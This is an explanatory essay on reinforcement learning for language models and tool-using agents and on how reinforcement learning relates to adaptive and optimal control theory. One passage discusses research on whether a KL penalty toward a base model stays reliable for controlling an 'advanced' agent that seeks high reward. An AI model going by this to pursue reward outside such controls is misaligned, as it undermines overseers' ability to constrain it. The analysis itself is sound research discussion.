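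This view also makes plain what the difficulty is. The developers have the dynamics, and they have the reward too, since the reward model or checking program runs on their own computers. What they lack is the ability to search. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁴⁹ answers of 500 tokens. The training problem therefore resembles chess more than the control of an unfamiliar machine, and it fits Bertsekas's condition on size better than Recht's condition on ignorance. (If people score each answer directly, the reward is unknown as well.)

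The case for calling it sequential is that the model makes 500 choices in order, each choice limits what can follow, and one bad early choice can spoil everything after it. This creates the usual credit assignment problem, because a single score has to be divided among hundreds of choices. Wang (2026), in *What objective is reasoning solving?*, describes reasoning as "pathfinding in token space", where the steps matter as well as the destination.

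For the simplest training algorithm, the choice between these views changes nothing. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

slope of ln π(answer | prompt) = Σ slope of ln π(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Multiplying the left side by the score gives the bandit's policy gradient, and multiplying the right side by the score gives the sequential policy gradient, so the two gradients are equal.

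The views differ when the trainer tries to reduce the noise in that gradient. Suppose a model attempts an equation in two stages. It sets the problem up correctly half the time, and after a correct set-up it finishes correctly 80% of the time. After a wrong set-up it always fails, so its overall success rate is 0.4. Consider an answer with a correct set-up and a mistake near the end, which scores 0.

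- A bandit method subtracts the average score for the prompt and gives every token the same credit, 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. The update makes the correct set-up less likely.
- A sequential method compares the chances of success before and after each stage. The set-up raised them from 0.4 to 0.8 and earns +0.4, while the slip lowered them from 0.8 to 0 and earns −0.8.

The bandit method is still right on average. When the set-up is correct, the credit is 0.6 in 80% of answers and −0.4 in the rest, which averages +0.4. This credit is noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across these answers, while the sequential method's credit for this stage does not vary if its estimates are exact.

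Two standard algorithms illustrate the two views. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several answers to a prompt and compares each score with the group's average, which is the bandit method. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in its usual form, trains a critic that estimates the value of every partial answer. The sequential method needs such estimates, which can come from a trained critic or from sampling. Because the dynamics are known, a trainer can have the model continue any partial answer a hundred times, which would estimate the 0.8 in the example to within about 0.04. Sampling this way is much harder with a physical robot, which can't easily be returned to the middle of a fall.

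For a model that only writes text, then, "bandit" describes the problem correctly and "sequential" describes a useful way to solve it.

### What tools and long tasks change

When a model can run code, search the web or ask a user questions, part of the text it must respond to comes from outside. Suppose a program fails for one of eight equally likely reasons, each needing a different repair, and running a test shows which. A model that must write its whole answer in advance and can include only one repair succeeds one time in eight. If it can read the test result first, it can succeed every time. A policy can therefore do better than any fixed string of tokens, so the equivalence between plans and policies that supported the bandit view no longer holds.

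The other conditions change with it. The developers no longer know the full dynamics, because they cannot predict how a website or a person will reply, so the problem now also meets Recht's definition. The text so far is no longer the state, because the state now includes files, databases and other people's intentions. If the task runs so long that the model has to summarise its earlier work and discard the original, it may lose some of what it observed. Some actions are also irreversible. A trainer can restore a copy of a computer's file system to an earlier point and try again from there, but cannot unsend a message to a customer.

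The policy gradient formula does not show this change, because the terms for tool outputs drop out of it just as those for a robot's dynamics do. The trainer sums the scores of the model's own tokens, skips the tokens that a tool returned, and otherwise runs the same code as before, so it is easy to mistake the new problem for the old one.

A single pass-or-fail score at the end of a run is less useful for training when tasks are long. It carries at most one bit of information, whether the run took ten seconds or two hours. To estimate a success rate near one half with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the trainer needs 100 runs. Run one after another, these take 17 minutes for ten-second answers and more than eight days for two-hour tasks. Running them in parallel saves time but requires the same computation. Trainers therefore have a reason to reward intermediate results, though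 each such reward adds another approximate description of what the designer wants. The computation required also fits the expectation in *The Rise of Reasoning Models* that, with agents, reinforcement learning may use more than a small share of training computation.

### Claims that change meaning

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) recalled saying on Facebook that when people asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and that he thought this was right at least 70% of the time. The remark is narrower than it sounds, because Irpan explains in the same essay that he always uses "RL" day to day to mean deep reinforcement learning, which relies on large neural networks. He is unsure whether his criticisms carry over to smaller problems with linear models or tables.

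Under Recht's definition, the remark would cover cases where it is plainly wrong. In the unit-mass experiment, the learner that fitted the dynamics needed only a tiny fraction of the samples that policy gradient did. For someone who uses "reinforcement learning" to mean policy gradient, that experiment shows that reinforcement learning is wasteful. For someone who uses Recht's definition, both learners were doing reinforcement learning and one of them was very efficient. (Irpan's remark has also aged, since trainers now apply deep reinforcement learning to language models routinely.)

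Research benchmarks have the same ambiguity. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, groups Atari games, simulated control tasks and GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as standard tests of reinforcement learning. He argues that nobody cares about these tests for their own sake, and that results on them matter only because they are implicitly expected to transfer to some other problem, which researchers have yet to specify. As a result, he argues, researchers have no agreed way to rank algorithms from benchmark results, which is why variants of PPO remain in heavy use after a decade. The definitions give another reason to doubt that results will transfer. An Atari agent has to cope with a game whose rules it was not given, while a model that answers a school mathematics problem in plain text has no dynamics to learn, so an improvement in exploration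 may matter a great deal in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

Confusing the two meanings can affect larger conclusions, including those about AI safety. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025) describes all cutting-edge language models as "RL agents" that a penalty keeps close to a base model that only predicts text. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* uses "reinforcement learning agents" for a class of algorithms that is in many ways more like MuZero than like language models. MuZero is a 2019 DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it.

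Both descriptions are defensible. Language models qualify because their training uses scores, and MuZero belongs to a different class because it compares predicted outcomes before every move. Training by policy gradient does not establish that today's chatbots choose each word by working out which one will earn the most reward, though a reader who combines the two descriptions without noticing the difference could conclude this. The reward determines how the parameters change during training, and the finished model can write without computing any reward. It might still have learned to plan towards some goal internally, but that would need separate evidence.

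The difference matters for the main result of *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, which is that the penalty becomes unreliable for controlling an "advanced" agent when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy. Whether a chatbot is advanced enough for this result to apply depends on how well it finds high-reward behaviour that is only slightly unlikely under the base model. Knowing that its developers trained it on scores is not enough to determine this.

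## How reinforcement learning relates to control theory

In *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) argued to control engineers that reinforcement learning and control theory study the same problem.

### The case for one problem

Each word of the title stands for a premise.

- **Control.** Both fields choose the inputs of a dynamical system so that its behaviour meets an objective.
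- **Optimal.** In a tracking problem, the designer supplies a reference trajectory, such as the height an autopilot should hold, and the main concern is stability. In an optimal control problem, the designer supplies a cost, and finding the trajectory is part of the task. Nobody can write down in advance how a two-legged robot should move its limbs, but a designer can ask it to move forward without falling. Reinforcement learning addresses this kind of problem.
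- **Adaptive.** The controller has no accurate model at the start and has to improve from measurements.
- **Direct.** It improves its policy or its value estimates without first fitting a model of the system.

Sutton and colleagues used Q-learning as their example and argued for it on computational grounds. A controller that refits its model after every step has to sweep through all the states again, whereas a Q-learning update only compares the values of the actions in one state and adjusts a single number. They conceded that this matters little for linear regulation, where solving the model takes little computation. They did not compare how much data each approach needs, and Tu and Recht later found that fitting a model needs less data for linear systems.

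Describing reinforcement learning as "direct" and "adaptive" control suits Q-learning better than it suits the whole field. Dreamer is not direct, because it learns a model of its environment. The word "adaptive" also fits poorly, because control engineers usually use it for methods that adapt during operation. The Stanford lecture *Intro to learning; System identification and adaptive control* (2026) sorts methods by when they learn. System identification uses data gathered before operation, adaptive control learns within a single run, and reinforcement learning typically learns over many runs with a reset between them. A robot policy that developers train in a simulator and then freeze is not adaptive in the engineers' sense.

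Bertsekas avoids this difficulty by finding the common ground in approximate dynamic programming, which does not require the model to be unknown. Vernade and colleagues make the broadest claim, that both fields study how to select actions that make a dynamical system behave as desired, and that many of their differences come from assumptions and priorities. This is hard to dispute, but it is general enough to include a thermostat. Adaptive control, the part of control theory in which controllers also learn while they act, is a better test of how the two fields relate.

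### Following a reference model

Adaptive control grew out of aircraft design in the 1950s. A controller with fixed gains worked only in a small range of flying conditions, and engineers wanted one that retuned itself. Their best-known method is model-reference adaptive control, which the system dx/dt = 0.2x + u can illustrate. Suppose the engineer does not know the coefficient 0.2. Her design has four parts:

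1. A reference model describes the response she wants. Here it is dx_m/dt = −x_m + r, where r is a command, for instance from a pilot. It takes the place of a cost function.
2. A controller has an adjustable gain k, with u = −kx + r.
3. A matching assumption states that some gain would make the controlled system behave exactly like the reference model. That gain is 1.2, since 0.2 − 1.2 = −1. She needs to know that such a gain exists, but not its value.
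4. An update law changes the gain while the system runs: dk/dt = γex. Here e = x − x_m is the gap between the system and the reference model, and γ sets the speed of adaptation.

To see why this works, subtract the reference model from the controlled system, which gives de/dt = −e − (k − 1.2)x. Then take the Lyapunov function

U = e² + (k − 1.2)²/γ

Its rate of change is

dU/dt = −2e² − 2e(k − 1.2)x + 2(k − 1.2)ex = −2e²

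The engineer chose the update law so that the two terms containing the unknown 1.2 cancel. U therefore never increases, so the gap and the gain both stay bounded. If the command is bounded, the gap also shrinks to zero. Stanford's lecture gives the same argument for moving an object of unknown mass.

The gain can settle at a value other than 1.2. If the command and reference state are zero, γ = 1 and the gain starts at zero, a system that starts at x = 0.5 ends with a gain of 0.74, and one that starts at x = 2 ends with a gain of 2.21. Both systems are stable because stability requires only a gain above 0.2. Vernade and colleagues consider it a notable achievement that many adaptive controllers work without persistent excitation, learning only what the task requires.

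The guarantee has limits even when its assumptions hold. With γ = 0.01, the state rises from 0.5 to 2.06 before the gain has adapted enough to stop it. This is consistent with the proof, which shows only that the error stays bounded. The engineer must also know the sign of the action's effect, because with the wrong sign the update would move the gain in the wrong direction. Vernade and colleagues compare the matching assumption to realisability in learning theory, the assumption that the family of policies contains the right one. Guarantees for copying an expert relied on the same kind of assumption.

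### How adaptation became unstable

The update law above corrects an earlier one. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field's core mechanism to the "MIT rule" of 1958, which moves each gain in the direction that reduces the squared gap. In the example, this gives dk/dt = −γe × (slope of e with respect to k). A change of gain affects the state only gradually, so that slope is a smoothed and delayed version of −x. Engineers found that this delay could make the adaptation unstable. From the mid-1960s they derived update laws from Lyapunov functions instead. In the example, this replaces the delayed signal with x itself.

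Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that existing algorithms, including the Lyapunov designs, could become unstable when the real system had fast dynamics that the model left out or when a disturbance affected its output.

The example shows one way this can happen. When the command is zero, the update law is dk/dt = γx², so the gain can rise but never fall. A constant push of 1, such as a steady wind, holds the state near 1/(k − 0.2), and the gain rises slowly for as long as the push lasts. With γ = 1, it reaches about 14.6 after 1,000 time units. In the engineer's model, a high gain is harmless. But if the motor has a delay of 0.1 that her model omits, the loop is unstable for any gain above about 15.6, and the gain reaches that level after roughly 1,200 time units. The state then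 swings more and more widely, and each swing raises the gain further.

The stability theorem remained true, but its assumptions did not hold for a real aircraft. An engineering journal printed the 1985 version of the work, and an editor wrote that it had "spurred much discussion" among adaptive control researchers for years and added a commentary by Åström.

Annaswamy and Fradkov sort the repairs into two groups. One keeps the update law and requires a command signal varied enough to keep the estimates accurate. The other changes the law. In the example with a constant push of 1 and γ = 1, three common changes have these effects:

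| Repair | Change to the update | Final gain | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | subtract 0.1k from dk/dt | 2.3 | with no push at all, the state settles at 0.14 instead of 0 |
| Dead zone | stop adapting while the state is within 0.5 of the target | 2.2 | errors below 0.5 remain |
| Projection | never let the gain exceed 5 | 5 | the engineer must know that a gain below 5 is enough |

Leakage is the same technique as weight decay in neural network training, which pulls every weight towards zero. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, used a smooth form of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics when the controller can measure the full state. Vernade and colleagues describe a recent dead-zone method that makes the remaining error as small as the designer likes, even when the parameters are very uncertain. According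 to a timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021), wide industrial use and renewed interest from aerospace came after the robustness work.

### Direct and model-free, indirect and model-based

The textbook *Adaptive Control* credits Kalman with probably introducing indirect adaptive control in 1958, for digital process control. Direct adaptive control first appeared in model-reference systems for aircraft. The distinction resembles the one between model-based and model-free reinforcement learning:

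| | Fit a model, then design the controller | Adjust the policy or its values |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a reference | self-tuning regulator | model-reference adaptive control |
| Minimise a cost | certainty equivalence with a fitted model; Dreamer | Q-learning; policy gradient |

A self-tuning regulator adjusts its estimates to fit the data better, whereas a model-reference controller adjusts its gains to follow the reference better. According to Stanford's lecture, the self-tuning regulator's indirect approach is more flexible because an engineer can combine any estimator with any controller, but its correctness is harder to guarantee when the data lack variety.

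However, "direct" control methods can assume more about the system than "model-free" ones. The model-reference controller never estimates the coefficient 0.2, but its designer relies on knowing that the system is linear, which way the action pushes, and that a matching gain exists. Q-learning needs none of this knowledge, but it does need access to the state and a great deal of experience.

Many model-free programs also keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that they reuse for training. Vernade and colleagues point out that such a buffer can serve as a model of the dynamics, as the machine owner's three replayed observations did. Sutton and colleagues had already described a program called Dyna, which applies one learning rule to both real experience and experience generated by a learned model. A program can therefore easily combine the direct and indirect approaches.

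### Differences of substance and of custom

Control engineers traditionally guarantee a system's "bottom-line performance" before seeking its best performance, a distinction Li draws. In adaptive control, according to Annaswamy and Fradkov, the usual order is to find a stable controller, then estimate the parameters, and then optimise. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, usually starts from the reward.

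Maximizing expected total reward and guaranteeing against failure largely agree as aims for linear systems with quadratic costs, but in general they can conflict. Suppose a robot can run fast, earning a reward of 1 per step with a 1 in 10,000 chance each step of a crash that ends the run, or run carefully, earning 0.98 per step and never crashing. With a discount factor of 0.99, running fast is worth 99.0 and running carefully 98.0. The optimal policy therefore runs fast, although it has a 63% chance of crashing within 10,000 steps. A crash penalty above about 103 would reverse the choice, but the designer would have to know that in advance. The two aims thus differ in substance, though researchers can narrow the difference by adding constraints to the learning problem, as the literature on safe reinforcement learning does.

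A control engineer typically writes down equations for the machine and leaves a few parameters unknown. A reinforcement learning researcher typically treats the environment as a black box, largely by custom, even when it is a simulator whose equations are available. *Physics-enhanced reinforcement learning for real-time optimal control of dynamical systems* (Tomasetto, Botteghi and colleagues, 2026) uses the equations. Its method differentiates through the simulated physics over short horizons and uses a neural network to estimate the costate for everything afterwards. Dreamer's critic would estimate the value there. On two simulated tasks of navigating through unsteady flows, the method outperformed two standard model-free methods and two others that also differentiate through the physics. This is little evidence about systems whose equations are unknown or not differentiable.

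Recht points out in his blog post *Reticulating Splines* (2026) that training in a simulator is a form of optimal control. The difference is that people no longer write down the equations of motion. He adds that no one knows how accurate a simulator has to be. He mentions a paper on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model of a car worked as well as a more detailed one. But a small error in the wrong place can matter a great deal.

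Developers often deal with this by varying the simulator's parameters at random during training. Recht compares the practice to dual control, which also minimises expected cost over a distribution of parameters. The comparison is closest when the policy has memory, because it can then estimate the parameters from how the state responds, as a dual controller does.

Testing one parameter at a time can also mislead. For example, suppose a spinning satellite has two motors, with relative errors ε₁ and ε₂ in their strengths, and that under its controller it follows

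dx₁/dt = −(1 + ε₁) x₁ − 10 ε₁ x₂
dx₂/dt = 10 ε₂ x₁ − (1 + ε₂) x₂

The satellite is stable if only one motor has the wrong strength, whether that motor is too strong by any amount or has lost almost all its strength. But it is unstable if one motor is 10% too strong and the other is 10% too weak. Researchers in robust control, the branch of control theory that deals with model errors, developed tools for finding such combinations.

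Vernade and colleagues observe that a valuable contribution to control theory usually needs a formal guarantee, while reinforcement learning researchers put more weight on standard benchmarks and on solving hard tasks. Recht's slides, *Reinforcement learning through the optimization lens*, pair control with models and the journal *IEEE Transactions*, and reinforcement learning with data and *Science Magazine*. These differences are mostly a matter of custom, since theorists also prove regret bounds for reinforcement learning and control engineers also test their designs on hardware. Proofs cover only systems that satisfy their assumptions, a limitation exposed by the work of Rohrs and colleagues, and benchmark scores cover only the tasks in the benchmark.

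**Safety during learning.** In an earlier example, one policy gradient step moved the gain from 0.25 to 10.6, far outside the stable range. A simulator can be reset after such a step, but an aircraft could crash. Vernade and colleagues note that actor-critic methods search for the best final policy without considering performance during learning, and that violations may still occur along the way even if the designer includes safety in the reward. Regret includes the losses made while learning, but a crash adds only a finite loss. This difference between reinforcement learning and control is substantive because it depends on whether the system can be reset. A learner that can start again may fail thousands of times, while a controller with a single run has to keep the system within bounds from the first step.

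### Combining the two on a simulated robot

Vernade and colleagues tested whether adaptive control can help a learned policy when the system changes. They used the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot with six joints that has to run as far as possible in a fixed time. They trained a policy with soft actor-critic, which rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. The robot learned to run after about 200,000 of the million training steps, and its performance then levelled off.

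They then froze the policy and ran it for another million steps. After the first 200,000, they halved the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might. They compared three arrangements:

- In the plain version, the policy chose the torque on each joint. Its performance dropped sharply after the change, because the same torques now moved the joints differently.
- In the second version, the policy chose a desired angle for each joint, and a simple controller with fixed gains turned the difference between desired and actual angle into a torque. This worked as well as the plain version before the change and only slightly better after it.
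- In the third version, an adaptive controller also adjusted how strongly each torque responded to the joint's speed. It restored the joints' earlier behaviour, and the learned policy could again control the robot effectively.

The third version worked because the policy's desired angles were still suitable after the change. Near its usual motion, each joint behaves roughly like a spring with friction, and a torque that opposes the joint's speed acts like friction. The adaptive controller therefore only had to replace the friction the joint had lost. To build the controller's reference model, Vernade and colleagues fitted a linear model to 200,000 steps recorded with the fixed-gain version before the change.

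To make this work, Vernade and colleagues had to depart from the theory. Each time a foot hits the ground, the joint's motion differs greatly from the linear reference model, so the accumulated gap grew too large to be useful. They reset the reference model to the robot's actual state at every step and used only the one-step prediction error. They also adapted very slowly and kept the adjustable gain between −0.3 and 0.3, a form of projection. They acknowledge that resetting the model loses the guarantees that hold in the linear case. The Lyapunov function measures the accumulated gap, so its decrease no longer shows that the robot will stay close to the intended motion.

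The test also favoured the adaptive controller, because the designers knew that only the damping would change and let the controller adjust only the gain that could compensate for it. They did not compare it with a policy that kept learning after the change, an alternative they mention, or with one trained on randomly varied damping. The experiment shows that the two methods can work together on one simulated robot, but not that combining them is the best way to handle changing dynamics.

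### Is optimisation a sound foundation?

People who argue that reinforcement learning and control theory share one problem usually point to optimal control as the common core. In *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), Recht accepts this but argues that optimal control is a poor foundation for either field.

Recht disputes the claim that a suitable cost function and correct updating of beliefs give a universal method for making decisions under uncertainty. Exact solutions are infeasible for realistic problems with many steps, and the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete at best. People therefore use approximations and cannot be sure that these solve the original problem, so a system that its makers describe as an optimiser may be doing something else.

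Recht also criticises the modest view, common in control courses, that optimal control is a convenient way to organise a design. He agrees that choosing the weights Q and R is easier than choosing dozens of gains separately. But Doyle showed that the linear quadratic regulator loses its guaranteed robustness when a Kalman filter has to estimate the state. The one tractable problem is therefore robust only when the controller can measure the full state. Recht concludes that real robustness comes from engineering experience, years of simulation and pilot programmes.

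In a related post, *Maximum Principles* (2026), Recht argues that optimal control also changes the designer's job. With a PID controller, which responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, the designer fixes the form of the controller and tunes three numbers. With optimal control, she adjusts the problem until it resembles one she can solve. Recht compares this to reward shaping in reinforcement learning. Designing this way can hide why feedback works, and he calls optimal control "merely one tool in the toolbox".

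A method can be useful without finding an optimum, which answers the complaint about intractability fairly well. Barto wrote in a handbook article on reinforcement learning that it is usually more important for a learning system to keep improving than to reach optimal behaviour. Engineers can measure whether a new policy has a lower cost than the old one, even if neither is close to optimal. But continued improvement does not rule out fragility, because a policy can keep lowering its stated cost while becoming more sensitive to whatever the cost leaves out.

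A defender can answer the concern about fragility by pointing to cases where the guarantee holds. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), a lecture given a few weeks after Recht's post, covers the regulator's guaranteed robustness to relative errors in the model. In the running example, the optimal gain of 0.794 keeps the system stable if the motor's true strength is anywhere from 0.25 to 2.77 times the assumed value. Recht does not dispute such results. The disagreement is over how many real systems let the controller measure the full state, which the guarantee requires.

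Another reply is to keep optimisation but change the objective. Robust control minimises the worst-case cost over a set of possible errors. Recht objects that it is difficult, that few universities teach it, and that many people dislike how cautious its policies are. *Introduction to Online Nonstochastic Control* (2026), the abstract of a talk, describes a newer approach that makes no assumptions about the distribution of the disturbances. It aims for low regret against the best controller in hindsight from a chosen class, so that one method performs nearly optimally in both average and worst cases. However, low regret doesn't ensure good performance if the class contains no good controller.

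The history of adaptive control also shows that controllers can be fragile even when they do not optimise a cost. Model-reference controllers were designed for stability first and came with proofs, yet small unmodelled effects could still destabilise them. Engineers repaired them by adding what they knew about the machine, such as a ceiling on the gain or the size of a tolerable error. This supports Recht's view of where robustness comes from, but it also means that giving up cost functions would not by itself make controllers more reliable.
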